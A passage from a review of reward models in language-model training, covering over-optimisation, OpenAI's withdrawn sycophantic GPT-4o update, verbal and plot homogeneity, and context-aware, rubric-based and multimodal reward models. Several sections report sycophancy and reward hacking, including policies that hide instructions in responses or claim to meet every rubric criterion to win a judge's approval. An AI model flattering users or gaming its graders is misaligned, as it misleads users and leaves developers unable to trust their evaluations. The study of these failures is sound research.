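Later work has mostly reduced the computing that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that give one language model several scoring layers, or average the parameters of several reward models into one. However, ensemble members that share most of their parameters are more likely to make the same mistakes.

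For the qualities at issue here, shared errors are likely. If no rater recognised the apt condolence letter, every reward model trained on those raters' choices will undervalue it, and the low variance between their scores would look like confidence. An ensemble should help more if its members were trained on choices from different communities or professions. But taking the lowest score could penalise any response that one group disliked, which would favour the bland letter again. Using members with different base models might at least offset the leanings that Christian and colleagues traced to pretraining.

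### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation and similar methods have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this avoids over-optimisation. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to those in the dataset.

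Quality still rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting model. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula, d(a − b log d), fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The decline often began before training had completed one pass through the dataset, so repeated passes can't be the only cause.

The methods share a source of error with ordinary reward models. A policy trained on comparisons implies a score for every response, and the formula that Christian and colleagues used would recover it. That score reflects whatever separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones, including superficial features such as length, which smaller policies relied on more heavily. Correcting for length changed the balance between quality and KL divergence but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

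A developer who uses these methods also has no separate reward model score to compare with quality during training, so they can find the peak only through outside evaluation. These experiments used GPT-4 as the evaluator, so the curves would not show any loss of originality or tact that it did not detect.

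## Observations of released models and their writing

People who study a released chatbot usually don't know which reward model was used to train it, as researchers do in a training experiment. A habit in the chatbot's writing could come from its original training text, the example responses it imitated, its reward signals or hidden instructions that the developer adds to each conversation. Only the developer can check all of these, so developers' accounts are the most direct evidence of cause. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two cases.

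### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days because the chatbot had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals with different weights, and the update added one from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen even if every signal scores each reply as before:

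| Reply | Primary signal | User ratings | Total, weighted 80 to 20 | Total, weighted 50 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. A small group of users seemed to like the new version, but OpenAI judged this partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. The test was therefore likely to share that feedback's bias. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users' response was positive.

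OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. A user can rate a reply at once but may not discover for weeks that the advice was bad. OpenAI also acknowledged that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users, which is the problem of pooled preferences on a very large scale.

The explanation is plausible but not proven. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and the update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the user ratings.

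### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI traced a second habit more precisely. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common, usually in metaphors. As with the "galactic" stories, a single use was harmless, and the problem appeared only across many responses.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) links ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to "Nerdy", an optional personality with a playful style. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI compared training responses to the same task with and without creature words. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

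This comparison is better evidence than the timing of a release, but the responses may have differed in more than one word. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the signal may have rewarded the playfulness rather than the word. Training would make goblins more common in either case. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the signal came from a trained reward model or a prompted judge.

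The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. The absolute increases could still be very different. For example, mentions might rise from 100 to 300 per 10,000 responses with the instructions and from 1 to 3 without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from responses with the instructions to responses without them.

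Reusing the model's own responses as training examples could then reinforce the habit, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal from training, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

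Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reported that OpenAI gave Codex, its coding tool, a hidden instruction not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Someone who counted mentions of goblins in Codex's output without knowing about the instruction might wrongly conclude that training had removed the habit.

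### Overused words before and after preference training

Researchers can measure a model's verbal habits without access to its developer's records. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had several models write 2,000 pieces each from creative writing prompts, then divided the frequency of each word or phrase by its frequency in human text. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the ratio was 85,513 for the name "Elara", 2,882 for "shimmered" and 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs", a phrase that omits small words such as "against".

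The ratios for single words probably exaggerate how much the model overuses them. Paech and colleagues compared the model's fiction with word frequencies in general text, where "shimmered" is rarer than in novels. A name that people hardly ever use can also have a very high ratio without appearing in most of the model's stories. The phrase ratios are fairer because they compare the model's fiction with creative writing from Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg, although many of those books are over a century old.

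The phrases that models overused were similar within a model family but differed between families. This suggests that each developer's data or training contributes to the habits, but the comparison can't separate the effects of data from those of training.

Comparing a base model with its trained version comes closer to isolating the effect of preference training. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) gave both versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. The table shows how often some words appeared per million words.

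| Word | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 |

The trained model clearly used "nuanced" more often than the base model did, but the measured increase of 8,343% is very imprecise because the base model used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words. The trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it also used 813 of them significantly more often than the original human abstracts did.

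The two versions differ in more than preference training, because Meta also taught the trained version to follow instructions, use tools and refuse unsafe requests. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to cause overuse of particular words, but they did not test them separately. Llama 3's preference training also includes direct preference optimisation, so the result is better evidence about training on preferences in general than about reward models. Paech and colleagues cite a narrower comparison by Robert Kirk and others, which found that RLHF significantly reduced the diversity of a model's output relative to supervised fine-tuning alone.

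Juzek and Ward tested whether raters like the overused words that Llama's training had promoted. They made 30 pairs of abstracts. The two abstracts in each pair came from the same keywords and were similar in length, but one contained far more of these words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers whom technology companies often hire to compare responses, and excluded 187, mainly for failing attention checks. The rest chose the abstract with more of the promoted words 52.4% of the time.

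This preference seems too weak to explain the increase by itself. A split of 52.4 to 47.6 corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1. With β at 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the favoured abstract by about 2.6, but "underscore" became 29 times as common. Either Meta's optimisation was much stronger than this, its raters had stronger preferences, or something else contributed.

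The training method can also reduce variety. Paech and colleagues trained Gemma to avoid its overused phrases, using pairs that contrasted the first token of an overused phrase with other tokens that would fit. Direct preference optimisation removed about 81% of the phrases but cut the variety of Gemma's vocabulary to 74–91% of its original level. Their own method, which limits changes to the probabilities of unrelated tokens, removed 83–92% of the phrases and kept variety at 95% or more. Both methods used the same pairs, so the preferences can't explain the difference. However, the pairs compared only single tokens, and training on whole responses may have a different effect.

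### Plots that recur

A model can avoid the phrases it overuses and still tell the same story. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of Franz Kafka's *Give It Up!*, in which a lost man asks a policeman for directions. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give up and turns away. GPT-4 wrote 100 continuations, and none resembled Kafka's. In 50 of them, the policeman told the man to take the second left, and 16 mentioned a bakery.

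Xu and colleagues measured this kind of repetition in 100 stories and plot summaries from Reddit and Wikipedia, and in versions by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3. They cut each story into short segments and had a model write 20 new continuations from each point before the segment under study. GPT-4 then checked which continuations contained a similar piece of plot. The segment's score is

Σ λʲ × (−log pⱼ) / Σ λʲ

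where pⱼ is the share of continuations from point j that repeat the plot element. With λ at 0.9, repetition from an earlier starting point counts for more, because the model had less of the story to guide it. An element that appears in half the continuations from every point scores 0.7, and one that appears in a single continuation out of 20 scores 3.0.

Human stories scored significantly higher than the models' stories, by more than 6 points for LLaMA-3. Comparing LLaMA-3's stories with GPT-4's continuations instead of its own raised their scores by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, so the two models seem to share many plot ideas. The scores correlated at 0.55 with people's ratings of how surprising each segment was.

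The size of the gap is hard to interpret. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so an element that no continuation repeats needs a substitute value. The published examples use 13.82, the value for a probability of one in a million. Going from one repetition to none therefore adds nearly 11 points, even though 20 continuations are too few to distinguish an uncommon idea from a unique one.

The comparison also favours the human writers, because a model's story comes from much the same source as the continuations it is compared with, while a human story does not. Xu and colleagues show that human plots are unusual for a model, but not that people's plots differ more from one another than models' plots do. Many people would probably have Kafka's policeman give directions too. A fairer test would compare each human story with other people's Reddit stories for the same premise.

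### Similarity across models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, examined a wider range of requests. In the main part of the study, 25 models each answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

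These numbers look less striking when compared with a suitable baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe this range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these answers had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

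Between 20% and 32% of these pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, 61% did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So some convergence remains after accounting for the shared topic.

When asked for a metaphor involving time, 43 models from the original study compared it to a river in 90% of their answers, and 15 newer models did so in 81%. People have used this metaphor since antiquity, so the models may be repeating a common human choice. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

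Schaeffer and colleagues also found that asking for unexpected or original metaphors made the most frequent idea less common. In the strongest cases, its share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

Jiang and colleagues do not settle why separate models give similar answers. Developers may use similar training text or train on output from one another's models, and typicality bias among raters could also push models towards the same answers. Giving the same requests to the base versions of these models would show how much of the similarity existed before preference training.

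### Reward models where raters disagree

Jiang and colleagues also tested how well six leading reward models and four language-model judges matched human ratings. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, and 25 people compared the responses in each of 500 pairs. Correlations with the human ratings were lower among responses of similar quality and among responses that divided the raters.

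Part of this fall is a statistical effect. Suppose a reward model's score is the average human rating plus random error, and the ratings and errors vary equally. The correlation between scores and average ratings is then 0.71. If we keep only responses whose average ratings vary half as much, it falls to 0.45, although the reward model is no less accurate on any response. Choosing responses that divide raters can have the same effect, because high and low ratings usually average to near the middle of the scale.

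A better test would measure the score gap between responses that split raters evenly, which should be 0. If a reward model scores one of two equally popular responses 1 point higher, optimal training with β at 0.1 multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 22,000. Small scoring errors between equally good responses could therefore remove a lot of variety. Jiang and colleagues suspect that reward models make such errors, but a correlation doesn't measure how large they are.

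### Suggestions that changed Indian writers' prose

A model's tendencies can also influence what people write themselves. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) describe an experiment with 60 people from India and 58 from the United States. Participants wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for leave. Some, chosen at random, received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

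The suggestions made both groups more productive, but the Americans gained more. They also made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans', in choice of subject as well as style. Some Indian participants described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. In an illustration by the researchers, a writer who meant to name the Bollywood star Shah Rukh Khan accepts the suggestion "Sylvester Stallone" instead.

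Participants were randomly assigned, so it is reasonable to attribute the change to the suggestions, though each of the four groups had only 24 to 36 people. The experiment does not show why GPT-4o made those suggestions. Its training text may have contained more about American life, or raters may have preferred American phrasing. Repeating the experiment with a base model and its preference-trained version would show how much preference training contributes.

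## Trials of reward models that adapt to context

Most reward models score a response, such as a condolence letter, without information about who will read it. Some researchers have tried adding a description of the reader or the situation to the reward model's input. Others have trained reward models to list what a good response to a given prompt needs before comparing the candidates.

### Stating the context

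Two people who compare the same pair of responses often agree only about 65% of the time. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) link this to details missing from prompts. The best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor, and the best answer to an etiquette question may depend on where they live. Raters have to guess these details, and their guesses differ. Pitis and colleagues therefore split the task into choosing a context and scoring the responses given that context. Their reward model takes the prompt, a response and a short description of the context as input.

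To test whether reward models use the context, the researchers needed examples in which only the context determines which response is better. They had GPT-4 Turbo write two responses and two contexts for each prompt, so that a different response is better in each context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other the economics of the topping. The context is either a criterion, such as including verified nutritional facts, or a scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition. A reward model that ignores the context is right half the time.

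Pitis and colleagues then further trained a 7-billion-parameter scalar model on about 34,000 examples, some of them from this dataset. The table shows accuracy when the models could see the context. The last column gives results on a separate dataset, in which the context is a system prompt (standing instructions to a chatbot).

| Model | Criterion | Scenario | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model before the extra training | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
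| Scalar model after it | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, as a judge | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The tests in the first two columns are easy by design, and people agreed with the labels at least 95% of the time in a small check. The gain of about 11 points in the last column is better evidence, because the extra training did not use that dataset.

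Reward models can still fail to follow a context that conflicts with how they usually score responses. In another test, the context asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor responses higher, so a model that followed it should have reversed most of its choices. On one set of comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge still picked the usual winner 86.5% of the time, compared with 29.3% for the newly trained model. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, even the trained model picked the usual winner about half the time.

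### The condolence letters with a known reader

In the earlier example, outsiders chose the apt letter 20% of the time and members of the community 90% of the time, and pooling their choices put it 0.36 below the generic one for every reader. A reward model that knows which group the reader belongs to can learn a separate gap for each:

outsiders: log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39

members: log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20

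With β at 0.1, a policy trained to the optimum would write the apt letter for members almost every time and the generic one for everyone else.

This works only if the reward model's input indicates who the reader is. If the only information is that 30% of readers are members, the average gap is 0.7 × (−1.39) + 0.3 × 2.20, or −0.31, which is hardly better than pooling. The apt letter scores higher on average once the probability that the reader is a member exceeds about 39%. A hint in the request could be enough. Suppose 60% of members and 20% of outsiders would mention a certain rite when asking for the letter. If a request mentions it, the probability that it came from a member is 56%, and the average gap becomes 0.63.

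Pitis and colleagues prove a general limit on the error in the gap:

error ≤ Σ p(z) × |error in the gap for context z| + Σ |estimated gap for z| × |p(z) − estimated p(z)|

where p(z) is the true probability of context z given the prompt. The first sum measures mistakes in scoring once the context is known, and the second measures mistakes in guessing the context. Suppose the reader is in fact a member, and the reward model has both groups' gaps right but puts the chance of membership at 56%. The first sum is 0 and the second is about 1.6, which accounts for the whole difference between the correct gap of 2.2 and the estimate of 0.6.

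A more detailed context makes scoring easier but is harder to guess. At the extreme, the context could include the preferred response. Scoring would then be trivial, but guessing the context would be as hard as the original problem of predicting which response is preferred.

A reward model can learn a separate gap for each group only if its training data record each rater's group and include enough choices from the minority. Even then, the group label doesn't help if the group's members disagree about the custom or if the policy never writes a suitable letter.

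Separate scores let a developer decide openly whose judgement counts when the reader is unknown. Pitis and colleagues mention one method, jury learning, in which the developer chooses the make-up of a panel and predicts its verdict. A panel with equal numbers of members and outsiders would choose the apt letter 55% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a different remedy, a reward model that estimates a distribution of scores for each response. A wide distribution shows the developer that people disagree about the apt letter, but Pitis and colleagues object that it doesn't settle which response is better in a given case.

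### Learning what a reader wants from past choices

Few users will write a description of themselves, so Pitis and colleagues tested whether a model could infer one. They created five imaginary users and had GPT-4 Turbo make each user's choices on the test set. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a profile of each user from a few of their other choices, and the trained reward model used that profile as context.

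| Information about the user | Average agreement with the user's choices |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| The original profile | 80.3% |

Results varied widely between users. Without a profile, the reward model's default preferences matched one user's only 31% of the time. A profile based on 32 choices raised this to 76%. For another user, a profile based on the same number of choices raised agreement only from 53% to 61%.

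Real users would probably be harder to learn about. GPT-4 Turbo both made the choices and inferred the profiles, and an imaginary user with a written profile is likely to be more consistent than a person.

A test on real choices from Chatbot Arena suggests that the main difficulty is guessing the context. The trained reward model agreed with users' choices 77.2% of the time without any context and 78.1% with a context that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and the two responses. Agreement rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 had also seen which response the user chose. That context contained a clue to the answer, so no deployed system could reach 90.9% this way, but the result shows how much a good description of the user's aims might add.

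### Writing criteria before judging

A reward model can also generate criteria meant to fit each prompt. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model with 27 billion parameters. It reads a prompt with one or more responses, writes principles for judging them, critiques each response and gives it a score from 1 to 10.

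The quality of the principles affects how accurately a model judges. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write its own principles before judging difficult chat responses. Its accuracy barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. When they kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8%. The smaller Gemma model improved from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and to 68.0% with the filtered ones. But filtering required the correct verdicts, which a developer would not have for new prompts.

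Liu and colleagues therefore trained the reward model to write better principles. It received a reward of 1 when its scores identified the labelled winner and −1 otherwise. The finished model, DeepSeek-GRM, averaged 69.9% on four general benchmarks, against 67.5% for a version that did not write principles. A scalar model with the same base and compatible training data averaged 68.6%, so the overall advantage over scalar scoring was small. The scalar model was 7 points better on the benchmark of responses with checkable answers, while DeepSeek-GRM was 11 points better on RMB, another general benchmark.

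DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same responses several times, with different principles each time, and add up the scores. With 32 judgements, its average rose to 71.0%. When a second model discarded the half of the judgements that looked least reliable, the average rose to 72.8%.

Adding up judgements could bring back the problem of pooled raters, however. Suppose the model accounts for the family's customs in only three of ten judgements, and in those it gives the apt letter 9 points and the generic one 6. In the other seven, it gives the apt letter 6 and the generic one 8. The generic letter wins by 74 points to 69, and more judgements would make that result more certain without making it more appropriate.

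In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a family of generative reward models that first sort each task into one of two types. For a task that needs reasoning or domain knowledge, the model solves the problem itself and checks the responses against its solution. For open-ended conversation or questions of style, it writes a set of weighted criteria, explains them, and compares the responses on each one.

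The rubrics themselves seem to contribute little of the improvement. Chen and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured its accuracy on RewardBench:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model as a judge | 85.8% |
| With reinforcement learning | 89.5% |
| With rubrics as well | 90.1% |
| With sorting by task type as well | 90.8% |
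| With example judgements by stronger models as well | 91.4% |

Rubrics added 0.6 points, while reinforcement learning alone added 3.7. RewardBench may understate the value of rubrics because many of its rejected answers contain definite errors. The full method beat training on verdicts alone by an average of 3.8 points across three benchmarks.

A rubric can give accuracy the most weight, but it can't supply the knowledge needed to judge accuracy. In a published example about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, RM-R1 sensibly gives accuracy the largest weight, 40%. It then criticises one response for listing vision loss as a symptom, calling it untypical, although sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and impair vision.

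### One reward model on writing, law and culture

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen version of RM-R1 has been tested on creativity, cultural sensitivity and domain expertise. It is called RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B in *Beyond Correctness*, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B in the legal study by Huang and colleagues, and RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B in the CARB study by Zhang and colleagues. These names very probably refer to the same model, because Chen and colleagues list only one model of this size built on Qwen's instruction-following model.

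| Test | RM-R1 | Its base model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing, English | 81.8% | not tested | 50% |
| Creative writing, Chinese | 73.3% | not tested | 50% |
| LegalRewardBench | 68.2% | 65.8% | 50% |
| CARB in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese | 54.6% | 62.6% | 25% |
| M-RewardBench in the same languages | 77.8% | 77.1% | 50% |

Wherever the base model was also tested, RM-R1's training made little difference or lowered its scores. Its lead over the base model in law is small enough to be due to chance, and it did slightly worse on legal drafting. On CARB, it scored 8 points lower than its base. Another RM-R1 model, built on a version of Qwen that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's examples, also did worse than its base, at 37.1% compared with 41.3%.

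It is therefore unclear how much RM-R1's training contributed to its success on creative writing. The base model might already have been good at judging those pairs.

The Qwen version's lead over the DeepSeek-based version on these pairs may come from an extra training step. Chen and colleagues first trained the Qwen version on about 8,700 example judgements from models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but skipped this step for the DeepSeek version. However, o3 itself scored below 50% on the English writing pairs, so copying o3's preferences can't fully explain the Qwen version's result. Testing the base model on WritingPreferenceBench would be an easy way to find out how much the training helped.

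RM-R1's training data included more than the mathematics and code that Zhang and colleagues blame for its weak cultural results. Chen and colleagues trained it on 8,000 code comparisons, 10,000 mathematics comparisons and a cleaned portion of a general preference dataset of 80,000 pairs. The general data may have contained few comparisons that depended on culture.

### Criteria for a particular culture

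In Think-as-Locals, Zhang and colleagues use two rewards to train a reward model to write cultural criteria before giving a verdict. The first, as in RM-R1, is 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The second measures whether the criteria made the correct verdict more likely, by comparing that verdict's log probability after the criteria with its log probability when the model answers without writing them.

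Suppose the model would give the correct verdict a 60% chance without writing any criteria. If its criteria raise this to 90%, the further reward is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. If they lower it to 30%, the reward is about −0.69.

The reward for criteria doesn't depend on whether local people would accept them. A criterion such as "prefer the response that names China" would earn a reward if it favoured the labelled winner. In the researchers' own tests, removing the reward for correct verdicts reduced accuracy most. The reward for criteria mainly kept the model's writing and the length of its responses more stable.

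The accuracy gains were large. The table shows results for models built on Qwen2.5-7B, all on the same three languages.

| Training | CARB | M-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 77.1% |
| RM-R1, original data | 54.6% | 77.8% |
| RM-R1, retrained on Zhang and colleagues' data | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| Think-as-Locals, on the same data | 78.8% | 80.4% |

Most of the gain seems to come from the data. Retraining RM-R1 on the new data raised its CARB accuracy by 20.9 points, and switching from RM-R1 to Think-as-Locals added another 3.3. Zhang and colleagues don't list a scalar model retrained on the same data, so the comparison doesn't show whether written criteria were necessary.

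The training set combined two existing collections with data that Zhang and colleagues curated. If they made their examples the same way as CARB's, with wrong answers taken from other cultures, some of the improvement could come from the model learning to spot that kind of error.

The method made the reward model less dependent on surface features. When the researchers repeated their editing test, the trained model was more sensitive than the base model to changes in cultural content, and less sensitive to removing the culture's name, switching the language or rephrasing the response. This is better evidence of cultural judgement than accuracy alone, because it makes it less likely that the model just relies on words like "in China".

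Larger models also benefited. Think-as-Locals raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on CARB from 63.6% to 82.1% and a 32-billion-parameter model's from 71.4% to 84.3%. Both beat the 76.0% scored by Qwen3-235B, a much larger judge without this training.

### Rubrics as a training reward

A developer can use a rubric directly as a reward instead of using it to choose between two responses. A grader checks each response against criteria written for that prompt, and the policy's reward is the weighted share of criteria the response meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal and others, uses this method in fields where no program can verify the answer. Huang and colleagues see potential in rubrics but warn that effective ones are hard to obtain in law.

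A rubric can include originality for a poem and a filing deadline for a letter about a court case, so averaging across prompts need not hide a quality that matters for only a few of them. But a quality missing from the rubric has no weight, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes.

The wording of a criterion can decide which response training favours. Suppose a rubric for legal advice gives 10 points for the filing deadline, 6 for naming the court and 4 for explaining which evidence to keep. One response gives the correct deadline and names the court but omits the evidence, so it scores 16. Another covers all three but gets the deadline wrong. It scores 20 if the criterion only requires a deadline, but 10 if the deadline must be correct.

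| Wording of the deadline criterion | Correct deadline, no evidence | Wrong deadline, all three points |
|---|---|---|
| "States a filing deadline" | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| "States that the deadline is 14 March" | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With β at 0.1, training to the optimum under the vague wording multiplies the odds of the dangerous response, relative to the safer one, by about 7, while training under the precise wording divides them by about 20. The precise wording works only because someone looked up the date in advance. If no criterion covers an error, as often happened with the medical errors in Farrow and colleagues' tests, training does not steer the policy towards the sound response.

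A policy may also learn to exploit the grader. Wang and colleagues describe policies that gain a language-model judge's approval by tailoring their formatting to it or hiding instructions in the response. With a rubric, the most obvious exploit would be to claim that the response meets every criterion, similar to the self-praise in *Writing-Zero*. A developer could revise the rubric as such exploits appear, much as Dynalize adds penalties during training.

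Better reasoning by the reward model does not necessarily solve this problem. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a study of generative reward models trained with GRPO. Models that reasoned before giving a verdict consistently beat models that answered at once on validation tasks. When the researchers used both kinds to train policies, however, the advantage shrank and often reversed. The survey gives no figures and doesn't name the tasks, so the finding is weak evidence about writing, culture or professional advice.

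The result is plausible because a written assessment gives the policy something new to influence. A response could raise its reward by steering the assessment towards criteria it meets easily. *Writing-Zero* provides contrary evidence, since its generative reward model produced a better policy than the scalar one. Liu and colleagues leave using DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work, so its benchmark results don't show how a policy trained against it would behave.

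### The risk of flattering the user

A reward model that adapts to users could learn to favour responses that tell them what they want to hear. Raters may prefer responses that affirm their views, as Wang and colleagues note, and a reward model can learn to score agreement as if it were quality. They also cite work by Pandey and others in which larger models were more sycophantic. This was apparently because larger models were better at inferring what a user believed, an inference that a user profile would make unnecessary.

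A reward model that adapts to context can favour a false answer by the same arithmetic that favours the apt condolence letter. Suppose 10% of raters believe that antibiotics cure colds, and 70% of the time they choose a reply that agrees with them over a correct one. Everyone else chooses the false reply 10% of the time. Pooling gives the false reply 16% of the choices and a score 1.66 below the correct one. A reward model that takes the user's belief into account would score the false reply 0.85 above the correct one. Most raters don't share the minority's preference, which is why pooling protects the user here and why it harmed the bereaved family.

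One reply is that a developer can let information about the reader affect the scores for tone, customs and level of detail, but not a separate score for factual accuracy. This should work for questions about antibiotics and colds. It is harder to apply when a grieving person wants a reply that affirms their faith, because the comfort is difficult to separate from the belief.

Developers can also write the context themselves, and Pitis and colleagues suggest using something like a system prompt for this when the designers know the field. A medical service could specify that advice must be safe for someone without medical training, whatever that person hopes to hear. The service would lose some ability to adapt to individuals, but users could not raise a false answer's score just by stating a belief.

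Defenders of personalisation can also point out that ordinary reward signals already encourage flattery. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update added ratings from users in general, not a reward model for each user. Who makes the judgements may therefore matter more than whether the score adapts. A developer could score condolence letters using the choices of many people from the community instead of the individual user's approval. Doctors could judge which medical advice is best for a patient with a particular history, including a patient with a mistaken belief.

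Wang and colleagues distinguish obvious phrases of agreement from a subtler form of sycophancy, in which a response builds an argument around the user's beliefs and leaves out the evidence against them. Penalising only the obvious phrases would miss this subtler form. To detect it, a developer could change only the belief stated in a user's profile and score the same replies again. A change in a patient's age or medication may justify preferring different advice, but a reply should not score higher for agreeing with a user's belief that antibiotics cure colds.

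## Trials of reward models that see references, tools, images or sound

A description of the reader is little help to a reward model judging a chest X-ray report without the X-ray. Suppose one report says the lungs are clear and another, equally well written, describes a shadow. A text-only reward model gives each report the same score whichever patient it describes. If 80% of patients have clear lungs, a model that always favours the "clear" report is right 80% of the time but wrong for every patient with a shadow.

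A multi-modal reward model takes in images, video or sound as well as text, so it could use evidence such as an X-ray. But extra input is not always enough. A reward model needs both the photograph and some knowledge of the ritual to notice that a caption misnames it. If a comic script works only when spoken, someone has to perform it before the model can score the sound, and the score then depends partly on the performance.

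### Adding an encoder to a reward model

An encoder is a network that converts an image or recording into lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built a scalar reward model by adding a scoring layer to an 8-billion-parameter model that accepts images, then training it on comparisons in the usual way.

In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained only the language model and the scoring layer, leaving the image and audio encoders unchanged. A reward model trained this way can't learn to use a detail that its encoder doesn't record. Most of the 317,000 training pairs came from existing collections. For about 69,000, GPT-4o wrote a preference that would favour one of the two responses, and other models checked that the label fitted. None of the pairs came from an audio task, so the reward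 model wasn't directly trained to judge sound.

Developers can also make preference pairs without human raters. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, changed one fact in a caption, such as "red" to "blue" in "two brown horses beside a red fence". Both captions have the same length and style, so the reward model usually needs the image to tell which is right. Some edits may still give the answer away, since a caption about blue horses would look wrong even without the image. When the losing caption came from a different image instead, the reward model reached 99% training accuracy but did worse on a benchmark than the untrained model.

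### General benchmarks and what their scores hide

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests correctness, knowledge, reasoning, safety and similar qualities with 5,211 comparisons, and the best models scored 72%. Jin, Yuan and colleagues' benchmark adds video, audio and 3D objects. The best model on it was right 66.5% of the time when ties were allowed, and models did particularly badly at judging generated audio, 3D objects and edited images. More recently, *You Only Judge Once* (2026) presented a benchmark in which people ranked eight responses to each of 240 prompts with images, and *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) presented one for answers about video.

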